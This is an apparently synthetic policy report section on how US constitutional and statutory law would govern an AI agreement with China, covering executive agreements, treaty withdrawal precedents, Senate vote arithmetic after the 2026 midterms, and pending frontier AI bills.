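The accord's board committees have a close precedent in finance. The New York Stock Exchange recommended around 1940 that companies have audit committees of outside directors, and made them a condition of listing in the late 1970s. Congress required independent audit committees for listed companies in 2002, after the accounting scandal at Enron. The voluntary practice took about sixty years and a series of corporate failures to become law, whereas the timescale in Amodei's warning about AI agents is 6 to 12 months.

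The 2023 commitments led to government action much faster. When the companies made them, the White House was already preparing an executive order and said it would pursue bipartisan legislation. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) followed in October. It called for mandatory reports from the largest developers, so sharing safety information with the government, which had been voluntary, was to become in part a legal duty. Trump later revoked the order, which shows how little protection this route offers without a statute.

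Trump's administration has left open the possibility of new rules. The accord he signed contains the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the framework binding. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start", and Basu quotes Amodei using the same words.

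Trump's other remarks suggest the opposite. Earlier on the day of the signing, he promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for guardrails, and in Shenzhen seven weeks later he again warned against regulation. The accord's sentence about future laws also does not commit anyone to propose one, so it is better evidence that the companies would tolerate such a law than that the administration plans to ask for it.

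Companies have more reason to take a voluntary standard seriously when they expect a stricter law if it fails. The government told them in 2023 that rules were coming, but in 2026 the pressure came more from the public. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll, taken less than two weeks before the signing, in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development.

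If the companies meet their January deadline and are willing to share their internal standards, Congress will have six sets to learn from when it writes a law.

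## What a president can agree to alone, and how long it lasts

A president can make many promises to foreign governments without asking Congress, just as the companies did not ask Congress before signing the September accord. The extent of this power depends mostly on what the promise requires of people in the United States. A president needs nobody's permission to warn China about a runaway AI agent, but would probably need a law to stop OpenAI from training a model because of a promise to China. Either kind of promise could end soon after the next inauguration.

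### How an agreement gets its form

The Constitution does not mention executive agreements, but presidents have made them since the country's early years. In its first 50 years, the United States made 60 Article II treaties and 27 executive agreements, according to The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement*.

State Department lawyers do most of the work of choosing an agreement's form, under the Circular 175 procedure, named after a 1955 departmental circular. The office that wants to negotiate sends a memorandum to the Secretary of State or a delegate, and the lawyers attach an analysis of the legal authority for the agreement. If the Constitution allows more than one form, they weigh eight factors, including past American practice, international practice, and the agreement's urgency, duration and need for formality.

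Of these factors, the risks to the whole country and the effect on state laws favour using a treaty to limit frontier AI, while the speed of the technology favours a quicker kind of agreement. The United States has no practice on such limits, so lawyers would have to argue from arms control, where presidents have mostly used treaties, or from trade, where they have mostly used congressional-executive agreements. The State Department also refuses to authorise a promise that would need a major new federal regulation until officials have consulted the White House budget office. A Commerce Department order applies these procedures to the agreements the department negotiates, so CAISI would have to follow them to make a binding agreement with a foreign testing institute.

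The State Department lists four presidential powers that can support a sole executive agreement: representing the nation abroad, recognising foreign governments, commanding the armed forces, and taking care that the laws are faithfully executed. Lawyers dispute how far these powers reach. The Congressional Research Service points out that Article II never mentions a power to "conduct foreign relations", although the State Department often cites one. In recent years the department has relied on Article II alone for a security agreement with Ukraine, an agreement on American forces in Ecuador, and agreements with Italy and Estonia on protecting classified information, but none of these governs what an American company may build.

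Presidents have gone further in trade, which the Constitution assigns to Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, presidents made deals with Japan and Taiwan in 2023, and with Britain and the European Union in 2025, without Congress's advance approval. Some of these deals are not binding, and their legal basis is contested. Congress later approved the Taiwan agreement but insisted on its own authority over trade. A president could try to make AI agreements the same way, leaving Congress to object afterwards.

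An earlier treaty can also authorise later executive agreements. The Supreme Court upheld one on criminal trials of American soldiers in Japan, partly because the Senate had approved a security treaty that provided for such agreements and knew this one was coming. If the Senate approved a framework convention like Singapore's, with a clause authorising later protocols, a president might be able to accept some protocols without another vote. The Senate could rule this out by attaching a condition to its consent.

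Congress has set one explicit limit that could affect AI. Section 2573 of title 22 of the U.S. Code requires a treaty or further legislation for any action under "this chapter or any other Act" that would obligate the United States to limit its forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner". President Nixon used legislation in 1972, under an earlier version of the rule, when Congress passed a joint resolution approving his interim agreement with Moscow to freeze the number of missile launchers.

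The statute's wording leaves room for argument. A political commitment creates no legal duty, so it arguably does not "obligate" the country. A president might also claim to be acting as commander in chief rather than under any "Act". That claim would be weak for a large arms reduction, since accepting it would defeat the statute's obvious purpose.

### What the courts have allowed

In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no power to do so, even during the Korean War. Courts still use Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in that case to judge presidential power. Jackson thought a president's power was strongest when Congress had authorised an action and weakest when Congress opposed it, with a "zone of twilight" in between where the two may share authority.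 An order to stop a private training run, with no statute behind it, would look a lot like Truman's seizure, because the president would again be giving orders to a private company on grounds of national security.

*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) shows how much a president can sometimes do in that twilight zone. To free the American hostages in Tehran, President Carter agreed to end many lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to an international tribunal. An engineering company with a claim against Iran sued. The Court upheld the arrangement. A law on economic emergencies authorized some of the steps, and for the rest the Court relied on Congress's long acceptance of presidential settlements of claims against foreign governments.

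An executive agreement can therefore take away a private company's rights, at least where Congress has long accepted similar agreements. Congress has no comparable history of accepting presidential limits on AI research, and the justices stressed that their ruling was narrow.

American courts may be unable to enforce even a treaty, as *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows. In 2004, the International Court of Justice told the United States to review the cases of 51 Mexicans whom American authorities had not informed of their right to contact a consulate. President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply. Texas refused, and it executed one of the men, José Medellín, in 2008 after the Supreme Court ruled in its favor. The Court agreed that international law required the United States to comply. But it held that the treaties were not "self-executing", meaning that American courts could not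 enforce the international ruling unless Congress passed a statute, and that a presidential memorandum could not replace that statute.

Congress has ample power to pass such a statute. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law protecting migratory birds because it carried out a treaty with Britain, which then acted for Canada. Lower courts had struck down an earlier version, passed before the treaty, as an intrusion on the states. Critics have worried since that the federal government could gain power over the states just by signing treaties.

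The Court could have reconsidered *Holland* in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Prosecutors had charged Carol Anne Bond under the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention for putting irritating chemicals on the door and mailbox of her husband's lover. The Court held that the law did not cover such a local crime, and it left *Holland* in place.

Neither case should matter much for limits on frontier developers. Their business crosses state and national borders, so Congress can regulate it without a treaty. The cases would matter more if an agreement covered how local schools or police use AI.

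An executive agreement can sometimes override state law too. In 2003 the Supreme Court blocked a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with the policy behind President Clinton's agreements with Germany and other governments. An administration that opposed California's AI law might cite that ruling, but in *Medellín*, a later case, the Court took a narrower view of what a president can impose on the states.

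### The duty to tell Congress

A president who can make an agreement without a vote in Congress usually still has to report it. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 gave the Secretary of State 60 days to send Congress any binding agreement that had taken effect without going to the Senate as a treaty. A 2022 amendment requires monthly reports that also cover agreements the United States has signed but that are not yet in force. Congress therefore has a chance to legislate before such an agreement takes effect.

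The amendment also created the duty to report significant political commitments. Under the State Department's rule in the Federal Register (2023), officials judging significance should consider, for example, whether the commitment matters to relations with another country, creates a new risk for the whole nation or requires changes to American law. The incident channel with China would meet at least the first of these tests.

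The chair or the senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee can also make the act apply to a commitment by writing to the secretary. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee did this for an arrangement with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States, and the secretary sent Congress the text the next month. The senior minority member of either committee can therefore get the text of an AI understanding sent to Congress without the majority's support, unless the exemption for the military and intelligence agencies applies.

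The Trump–Xi understanding on military AI may also fall outside the act, because it might have no text. Officials must write down binding oral agreements, but the Congressional Research Service finds it unclear whether they must also write down oral political commitments. The September accord is purely domestic, so the act does not cover it.

The government's record of compliance is poor. According to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that the State Department missed the 120-day deadline for publishing agreements on its website about half the time. The audit also found that the department used the same general sentence to state its legal authority for every political commitment it reported.

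Reporting an agreement to Congress does not stop it from taking effect. The Congressional Research Service (2023) describes a stricter model, "report-and-wait", under which the executive branch must submit the proposed text and Congress can use fast procedures to act on it. Congress could require this for AI agreements, but it would still need a two-thirds vote in both houses to block one over a president's veto.

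### An AI agreement with four clauses

Suppose American and Chinese negotiators produced a text with four clauses. Each government would report serious AI incidents to the other and admit the other's inspectors to large private data centres. No developer in either country could use more than a fixed amount of computation to train a model. Neither military would let AI start an attack without a human decision.

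| Clause | Likely form | Power needed at home | What is disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share incident reports | Political commitment or sole executive agreement | The president's diplomatic powers; a statute to compel reports from companies | How much a president can demand from companies under existing law |
| Admit inspectors | Article II treaty or congressional-executive agreement | A statute giving a right of entry, with warrants | Whether inspectors could ever enter without a warrant |
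| Cap training compute | Article II treaty or congressional-executive agreement | A statute with penalties | Whether emergency powers would be enough; whether a model is an "armament" |
| Limit military uses | Political commitment; a treaty or legislation if binding and militarily significant | Orders from the commander in chief | Which limits are "militarily significant"; how far Congress can control the president |

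The president could start sharing incident reports with Beijing immediately, because officials can pass on what they already know. The agreements with Italy and Estonia suggest that a binding agreement to share reports, with rules for protecting secrets, could rest on the president's Article II powers alone. But no federal law requires AI developers to tell the government about incidents, so the reports would depend on what companies chose to disclose.

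Congress could fix this with a law similar to the CLOUD Act, which authorises agreements that help police in one country obtain electronic data held by companies in another. The CLOUD Act limits these agreements to countries with "robust" protections for privacy and civil liberties. The same condition in an AI law would probably exclude China, so Congress would have to write a different condition.

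Inspections need more legal authority, because the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, and a treaty cannot override the Constitution. One model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Senate consented to in 1997. A year later, Congress passed a separate law letting international inspectors into private chemical plants, with a warrant if the owner refused. Courts allow inspections without warrants in a few closely regulated trades, such as mining and gun dealing. Frontier AI would be hard to put in that group now, although a licensing law might change that.

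The Senate also required that chemical samples taken in the United States stay in the country for analysis. Senators would probably want a similar rule for model weights. Because showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen counts as an export even inside the United States, Chinese inspectors might need export licences, which the executive branch could grant itself.

Of the agreement's clauses, the cap on training is the hardest for a president to carry out alone. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to demand reports from developers, but demanding information is much easier to justify than prohibiting a product. The main law on economic emergencies covers transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest, so it would be a poor basis for stopping an American company from training a model in Texas on its own chips. A president could use export licences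 to limit access to American chips abroad, or refuse to buy from companies that exceeded the cap. Some lawyers in a future administration might argue that the president could do more, but they would have to explain why *Youngstown* did not apply.

Even if the Senate approved the cap as a treaty, the House and Senate would both have to pass a statute to enforce it. A congressional-executive agreement would be simpler, because one bill could approve the agreement and create the penalties. Section 2573 would also matter if the cap covered models trained for the Pentagon. Applying it to civilian models would be harder, because nobody has settled whether a general-purpose model that can find software flaws is an armament.

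The president could carry out the military clause within the United States by order alone. A 2012 Defense Department directive had already required human judgment over the use of force by autonomous weapons, without a new act of Congress. A later president could rewrite such an order in a day, and a foreign government could not check whether commanders were following it. If the clause were made binding, section 2573 would apply if it restricted weapons that the armed forces rely on. A ban on autonomous drones could change how the military fights, while a ban on AI launching nuclear missiles would have little effect on it.

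A president would therefore do well to split the agreement into two parts. The government could start sharing incident reports and restricting military uses as political commitments while Congress considered inspections and the cap. But China might refuse to make the same political commitments until it knew whether Congress would approve the rest.

### Signed but not ratified

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI and human rights shows how little an American signature does by itself. The Biden administration signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. By 23 October 2026 the United States had not ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June.

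The convention is not yet in force, although some websites describe it that way. According to the Council of Europe, it needs five ratifications, including at least three from the organisation's member states. The EU is not a member state, so all three are still missing. If the fifth ratification came in mid-December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027, the start of the first month after the required three-month wait.

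A country that signs a treaty takes on a weak duty under international law not to defeat the treaty's purpose before deciding whether to join. It can end that duty by announcing that it will not join, as George W. Bush's administration did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The Dutch database lists no such announcement by the United States for the AI convention. In January 2026 Trump ordered a withdrawal from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional lawyers, but the order did not cover the AI convention.

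Ratification might have changed little for American companies anyway. Each party must either apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or address companies' activities through other appropriate measures. Norway chose direct application, and the EU will use its AI Act. The United States could have taken the looser second option and perhaps cited existing laws. The convention is therefore more useful as an example of how ratification stalls than as an example of binding rules on frontier AI.

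### How long earlier promises lasted

Later presidents have reversed American commitments of almost every form. The dates below show when each one applied to the United States.

| Commitment | Form | In effect | Delay before the exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order | Domestic executive order | October 2023 to January 2025 | None |
| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment | July 2015 to May 2018 | None |
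| Paris climate agreement, first time | Sole executive agreement | November 2016 to November 2020 | No notice allowed for three years, then one year |
| Paris climate agreement, second time | Sole executive agreement | February 2021 to January 2026 | One year |
| UN climate convention | Article II treaty | March 1994 to February 2027 | One year |

Biden's AI order lasted less than 15 months, because a new president can revoke an old order with a signature. The US AI Safety Institute survived the change of president, but Biden's Commerce Department had set it up without a statute, so Trump's could rename it and change its priorities without asking Congress. Trump's department kept the institute's basic job of testing models, probably because officials who disliked the word "safety" still wanted to know whether a model could help hackers. A later government is more likely to keep an arrangement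 it finds useful, whatever its legal form.

The Iran deal is the most discouraging precedent for talks with China. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium and close inspections in return for sanctions relief. The Obama administration treated the deal as a political commitment and did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty. Trump left the deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He could restore American sanctions because Obama had only waived them. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, when the deal's ceiling was 3.67%.

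A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask why Beijing should stop large training runs in return for a promise that might last one presidential term.

President Obama joined the Paris agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, classify it as a sole executive agreement, though some lawyers think it also drew on the 1992 climate convention and existing statutes. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but a party could not give notice until the agreement had been in force for three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. The United States left on 4 November 2020, the day after Trump lost the election, and President Biden rejoined within weeks of taking office.

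The second US exit from the Paris Agreement was faster because the three-year wait before a country can give notice had already passed. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025) records that the US gave notice on 27 January 2025, with the exit taking effect exactly one year later.

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 bodies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) lists 35 outside the UN and 31 within it. The legal change is smaller than the number suggests, because most of the entries are not organisations, conventions or treaties, as law professor Jean Galbraith finds in Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026). Many are informal groups or offices inside the UN. For the UN bodies, the memorandum in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States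 From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits.

The list includes the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise and the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments report their arms trade. It does not include the International Telecommunication Union, the IAEA or the network of AI testing institutes, but Trump said his review of other bodies was continuing.

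The UN climate convention is the most important item on the list. The Senate approved it without opposition in 1992, and no other country has ever left it. The United States gave formal notice on 27 February 2026 that it was withdrawing, so it will stop being a party a year later, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026).

The United States may have stayed in the climate convention for 33 years partly because it required little, and not only because the Senate had consented to it. American negotiators had insisted that its aim for emissions be non-binding. Trump stayed in throughout his first term, but in 2025, while the United States was still a party, it did not submit a required report on its emissions. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* concludes that the country was already acting much like a non-party. An AI agreement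 could fail in the same way if the government stayed in but stopped sending incident reports.

### Why the Senate's consent does not prevent an exit

The Constitution requires the Senate's consent to enter a treaty but does not mention leaving one. Presidents have done so on their own. In late 1978 President Carter announced the end of a defence treaty with Taiwan, and Senator Barry Goldwater sued. The Supreme Court dismissed *Goldwater v. Carter* the next year without deciding who was right, and no opinion had a majority. When George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Representative Dennis Kucinich brought a similar case. A district court refused to decide it because it considered treaty termination a political question.

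No one has persuaded a court to stop a president from withdrawing, but these cases do not prove that presidents have the power to do so. The Restatement of Foreign Relations Law, an influential summary by legal scholars, supports withdrawal by the president when international law permits it and neither the Senate's resolution nor a statute has set limits.

Harold Koh, a former legal adviser at the State Department, argues for a "mirror image rule", under which leaving an agreement would take the same kind of approval as joining it. A president would then need the approval of Congress or two-thirds of the Senate to leave an Article II treaty. The rule would give the Senate's vote more weight and reassure other governments, but presidents have not followed it and courts have not required them to.

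Even an explicit limit from Congress may not constrain a president who wants to withdraw from an agreement. In 2019 Congress required four months' notice before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory to observe military forces. The Justice Department argued that the waiting period interfered with the president's exclusive powers, and Trump gave notice of withdrawal in May 2020 without observing the waiting period.

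Congress went further in a defence law for 2024, which bars the president from leaving NATO without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* notes that the law conflicts with the Justice Department's 2020 opinion that the president alone has the power to withdraw. The law is untested, but a president who defied it would be at Jackson's weakest level, and a court might be more willing to hear that case than *Goldwater*.

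### Making a promise harder to undo

Of the four forms, a political commitment is the easiest to abandon, since a president can stop observing it. A sole executive agreement is the next easiest, but leaving it lawfully may require giving notice. Article II treaties and congressional-executive agreements are harder to reverse, mainly when Congress has also written the duties into American law. Even if the president can withdraw from the agreement without Congress, only Congress can repeal the statute.

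If Congress had capped training runs in a law that did not depend on the treaty, American companies would still face the cap after the president withdrew from it. A congressional-executive agreement has a slight advantage because Congress can approve it and enact its domestic rules together. An Article II treaty with a separate statute would be just as durable, but Congress might never pass the statute.

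A law also needs a government willing to enforce it. In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban, and Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement during 2025. An AI statute would be more secure if companies could not easily evade it when officials failed to enforce it, for example because chip suppliers or cloud companies were also liable.

An agreement's exit clause can matter as much as its legal form. A one-year notice period would give China time to respond before an American withdrawal took effect, much as early detection of cheating does in the earlier example of two racing countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice. A year is a long time in AI, where a few months separate the leading developers, so negotiators might struggle to get either government to accept it. A government convinced that its rival was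 cheating might also break the agreement without waiting for the notice period to end.

Rejoining an agreement can be quick. Galbraith argues that a later president could rejoin the climate convention using the Senate's 1992 consent, because the resolution is still in effect. Nevitt and Patel agree, and calculate that a president who took office in 2029 could return the United States to both the convention and the Paris agreement within 120 days. No president has tried to rejoin a Senate-approved treaty this way. If it works, the Senate's consent to an AI treaty would do more to help a later president rejoin than to prevent a withdrawal.

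## Whether Congress would support an agreement

A president who wanted to cap training runs or admit foreign inspectors would need new legislation, and possibly the Senate's consent to a treaty as well. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, after large gains in the November elections. The new Congress will probably be friendlier to AI regulation, but most routes to a binding agreement will still need some Republican votes in the Senate.

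### The votes after November 2026

Before the 2026 midterms, Republicans held 53 Senate seats and Democrats held 47, counting the independents who sit with them. *Midterms map shows Senate before and after* (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026) lists seven seats that Democrats took from Republicans, in Maine, Ohio, Iowa, Kansas, North Carolina, South Carolina and Texas. That gave Democrats 54 seats. Alaska and Mississippi were still undecided two days after the election, according to *The End of an Era* (2026), an analysis on an election-tracking website, so the final Democratic total will be between 54 and 56.

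The table assumes that all 100 senators vote and that every Democrat votes yes.

| Route | Senate votes needed | Republican senators needed | House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | 67 | 11 to 13 | No vote |
| Congressional-executive agreement or ordinary statute, if opponents filibuster | 60 | 4 to 6 | Simple majority |
| The same, with a guaranteed vote | 51 | None | Simple majority |
| Statute passed over the president's veto | 67 | 11 to 13 | Two-thirds |

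Senate rules let a minority filibuster most bills, holding them up until 60 senators vote to end debate. Congress has sometimes guaranteed trade agreements a vote by a fixed date, which rules out a filibuster. It could do the same for AI agreements, but opponents could filibuster the bill creating that guarantee.

An agreement's legal form can decide whether the Senate approves it. In 1993 the Senate approved the North American Free Trade Agreement by 61 votes to 38, which was enough because the agreement needed only a majority. A UN convention on disability rights received the same vote in 2012 but failed because it was a treaty and needed two-thirds.

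A treaty to cap AI training would need 67 votes in the Senate, and the statute to enforce it would then need 60. A congressional-executive agreement would need only 60 Senate votes.

### What decided earlier votes

Five Senate votes since the late 1980s show what has won over senators and what has put them off.

| Vote | President | Yes–No | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, March 1988 | Reagan | 83–0 | Approved |
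| Byrd-Hagel resolution on climate, July 1997 | Clinton | 95–0 | Non-binding warning to the president |
| Nuclear test ban, October 1999 | Clinton | 48–51 | Rejected |
| New START, December 2010 | Obama | 71–26 | Approved |
| Disabilities convention, December 2012 | Obama | 61–38 | Rejected, five votes short |

The Montreal Protocol had the support of President Reagan and the industry it would regulate. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had accepted international limits by 1986. American producers expected rules at home and wanted foreign competitors to face them too. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a country could not easily profit from refusing to join.

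Nine years later the Senate told President Clinton its terms for a climate agreement before negotiators had finished the text. The Byrd-Hagel resolution opposed any deal that limited emissions in rich countries without new commitments from developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The Kyoto Protocol set no limits for China or India, and Clinton's administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate.

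Senators do not always insist on identical duties. They approved the Montreal Protocol, which gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. But China was a much larger economic competitor by the time of the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. An AI agreement that restricted American companies but not Chinese ones would probably meet the same objection as Kyoto.

The test ban failed mainly because opponents doubted that monitors could detect small nuclear tests, or that the United States could keep its own weapons reliable without testing. Politics also hurt its chances. Republican leaders scheduled the vote with less than two weeks' notice and held it even though Clinton and 62 senators had asked for a delay. Only four Republicans voted yes.

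President Obama did more to win Senate support for New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. He promised about $85 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear weapons complex, a Republican priority. Military commanders and five former Republican secretaries of state endorsed the treaty. Inspections in Russia had stopped a year earlier, when the previous treaty expired, and New START would restart them. Thirteen Republicans joined the Democrats in voting for the treaty.

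The disabilities convention would have required far less of the United States, because it drew heavily on existing American law. Bob Dole, a former Republican leader of the Senate, came to the chamber in a wheelchair to support it. Opponents argued that a UN committee could interfere with parents who homeschooled disabled children. Only eight Republicans voted for the convention, and it failed. A treaty that requires little of the United States can still fail if senators see no concessions from other countries.

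The president worked for both successful treaties, the people who would bear the cost supported them, and other countries accepted limits that Washington wanted. Two cases are weak evidence, but a more recent vote fits the pattern. In 2022 the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment, which extended the Montreal Protocol to a group of refrigerants, by 69 votes to 27. Manufacturers wanted it, and Congress had already passed a law in 2020 to phase the chemicals down at home. Senators also voted 96 to 0 for an amendment that called for China to no longer be treated as a developing country under the protocol.

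A cap on AI training that covered China and included inspections would give senators the reciprocity they have wanted. Industry support would be harder to judge, because company leaders have asked for a slower pace without agreeing to specific limits. The Kigali Amendment suggests that a treaty is easier to approve once its main obligations are already in US law.

### How Congress has handled frontier AI

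Congress has shown more agreement on protecting state AI laws than on writing federal ones. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The House had passed the bill, with the ban in it, by a single vote. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, had tried to save the ban with a shorter version. Senator Marsha Blackburn, his partner in that compromise, withdrew at the last minute, warning that the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to StateScoop.

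The vote was not an endorsement of strong AI rules. Blackburn objected that Congress had not yet passed federal protections to replace the state ones, so she might accept preemption (overriding state law) in a different bill. State lawmakers saw little chance of such a bill. Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025) quotes Giovanni Capriglione, the main author of Texas's AI law, on "how close to impossible it would be to create a federal AI model".

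The administration kept trying to preempt state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court, and Senator Schatz's office later announced a bill by six Democratic senators to repeal what they call Trump's AI moratorium. When the White House published its legislative framework in 2026, Senator Warner's office complained that it "once again raises the threat" of preemption.

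Members of both parties also proposed federal safety rules. A July bill from Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, would require government testing of the most advanced models before deployment (Curi, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*, 2026). Two days later, House members of both parties introduced the original FRONTIER Act, which combined outside audits and incident reports with uniform national standards to keep rules from varying by state (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Another bipartisan House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

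Few of these ideas came to a vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

The most promising effort was in the Senate, where Cruz was working with the Republican leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Sources in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) called it the only bill with a chance before 2027. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

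Those talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Punchbowl, a Capitol Hill news outlet, reported that disagreements with Anthropic had put the deal on hold, according to Newsquawk. Anthropic wanted companies to be required to disclose risks publicly, and it opposed giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. The company had called that same month for a law that would let the government block unsafe models, so its objection shows that support for such a law can depend heavily on how it would be enforced.

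### One objection on 29 September

On the day Trump and six companies signed their accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes its main provisions:

- An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls.
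- Frontier developers would give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release.
- They would report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

Warner asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the recorded vote if no senator objects. Cruz objected, so the request failed. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

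This was weak evidence of what most senators wanted. Unanimous consent is normally used for uncontroversial bills, and Warner's bill did not yet have a number, so many senators might reasonably have wanted more time. Cruz said Congress should not act hastily. He thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and he wanted a role for independent judges and an answer to the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". He also said he shared concerns about AI safety and was still working on his own bill.

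The parties therefore disagree less about whether frontier AI is dangerous than about who should control it and whether states should keep their own rules. Two weeks before Warner's request, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to the Senate asking for mandatory standards and independent audits, and urging Congress to let states go further. The signatories ranged from the progressive consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. If Republicans insist on preempting state rules and Democrats refuse, Congress could fail to pass a safety law even if both parties want one.

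An international agreement need not settle this dispute, because a state law stricter than an agreed training cap would not put the United States in breach. But the same senators would vote on the agreement's domestic rules, and some would probably demand preemption of state laws in return for their votes.

### Three proposals in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious frontier AI proposals that were before Congress by early December. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in how much the government could promise another country and then carry out at home.

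| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval first | Commerce Secretary can block a model |
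| International promise it could support | To stop a particular dangerous model | To release only models that pass an agreed test | To limit the inputs or pace of development |

Under the revised FRONTIER Act, the president could promise to stop a model that another government had shown to be dangerous. But the bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would be a poor basis for promising that every American model will meet a common standard.

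Schiff's MONITOR Act would fit that promise better because it requires approval before release. If the United States and Britain agreed on a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, the regulator might refuse to approve any model that failed. But approval at release, like the early access in Trump's June order, could come too late to prevent damage during testing.

The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest. Its evaluators would test a model before a company used it, even internally. CAISI could also make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development. Computation is an obvious input, so CAISI might be able to cap the computation used in training without another vote in Congress. A president could then promise China a cap as a political commitment and carry it out through CAISI.

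That would solve much, but not all, of the president's legal problem. A company could argue in court that CAISI had set the cap to please Beijing instead of to reduce a danger, and a later administration could loosen the cap. The draft's evaluators would work for the US government, so admitting Chinese inspectors would be a separate step.

Another weakness is that most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, six months before Trump's term ends. Congress is unlikely to pass it that soon, because bills it has not passed by 3 January expire and have to be reintroduced.

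The parties have also moved apart on one bill. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the original FRONTIER Act with its uniform national standards, has not formally sponsored Trahan's revision, although the two are still talking. The SAFE AI Act draft is the only one of the three with a Republican backer.

The change of majority will help Democrats control the agenda. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to replace Cruz as chair. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that she published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks in October. Cruz will no longer decide which bills the committee takes up, but he can still object to unanimous consent and join a filibuster.

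### Voters, campaign money and CAISI's budget

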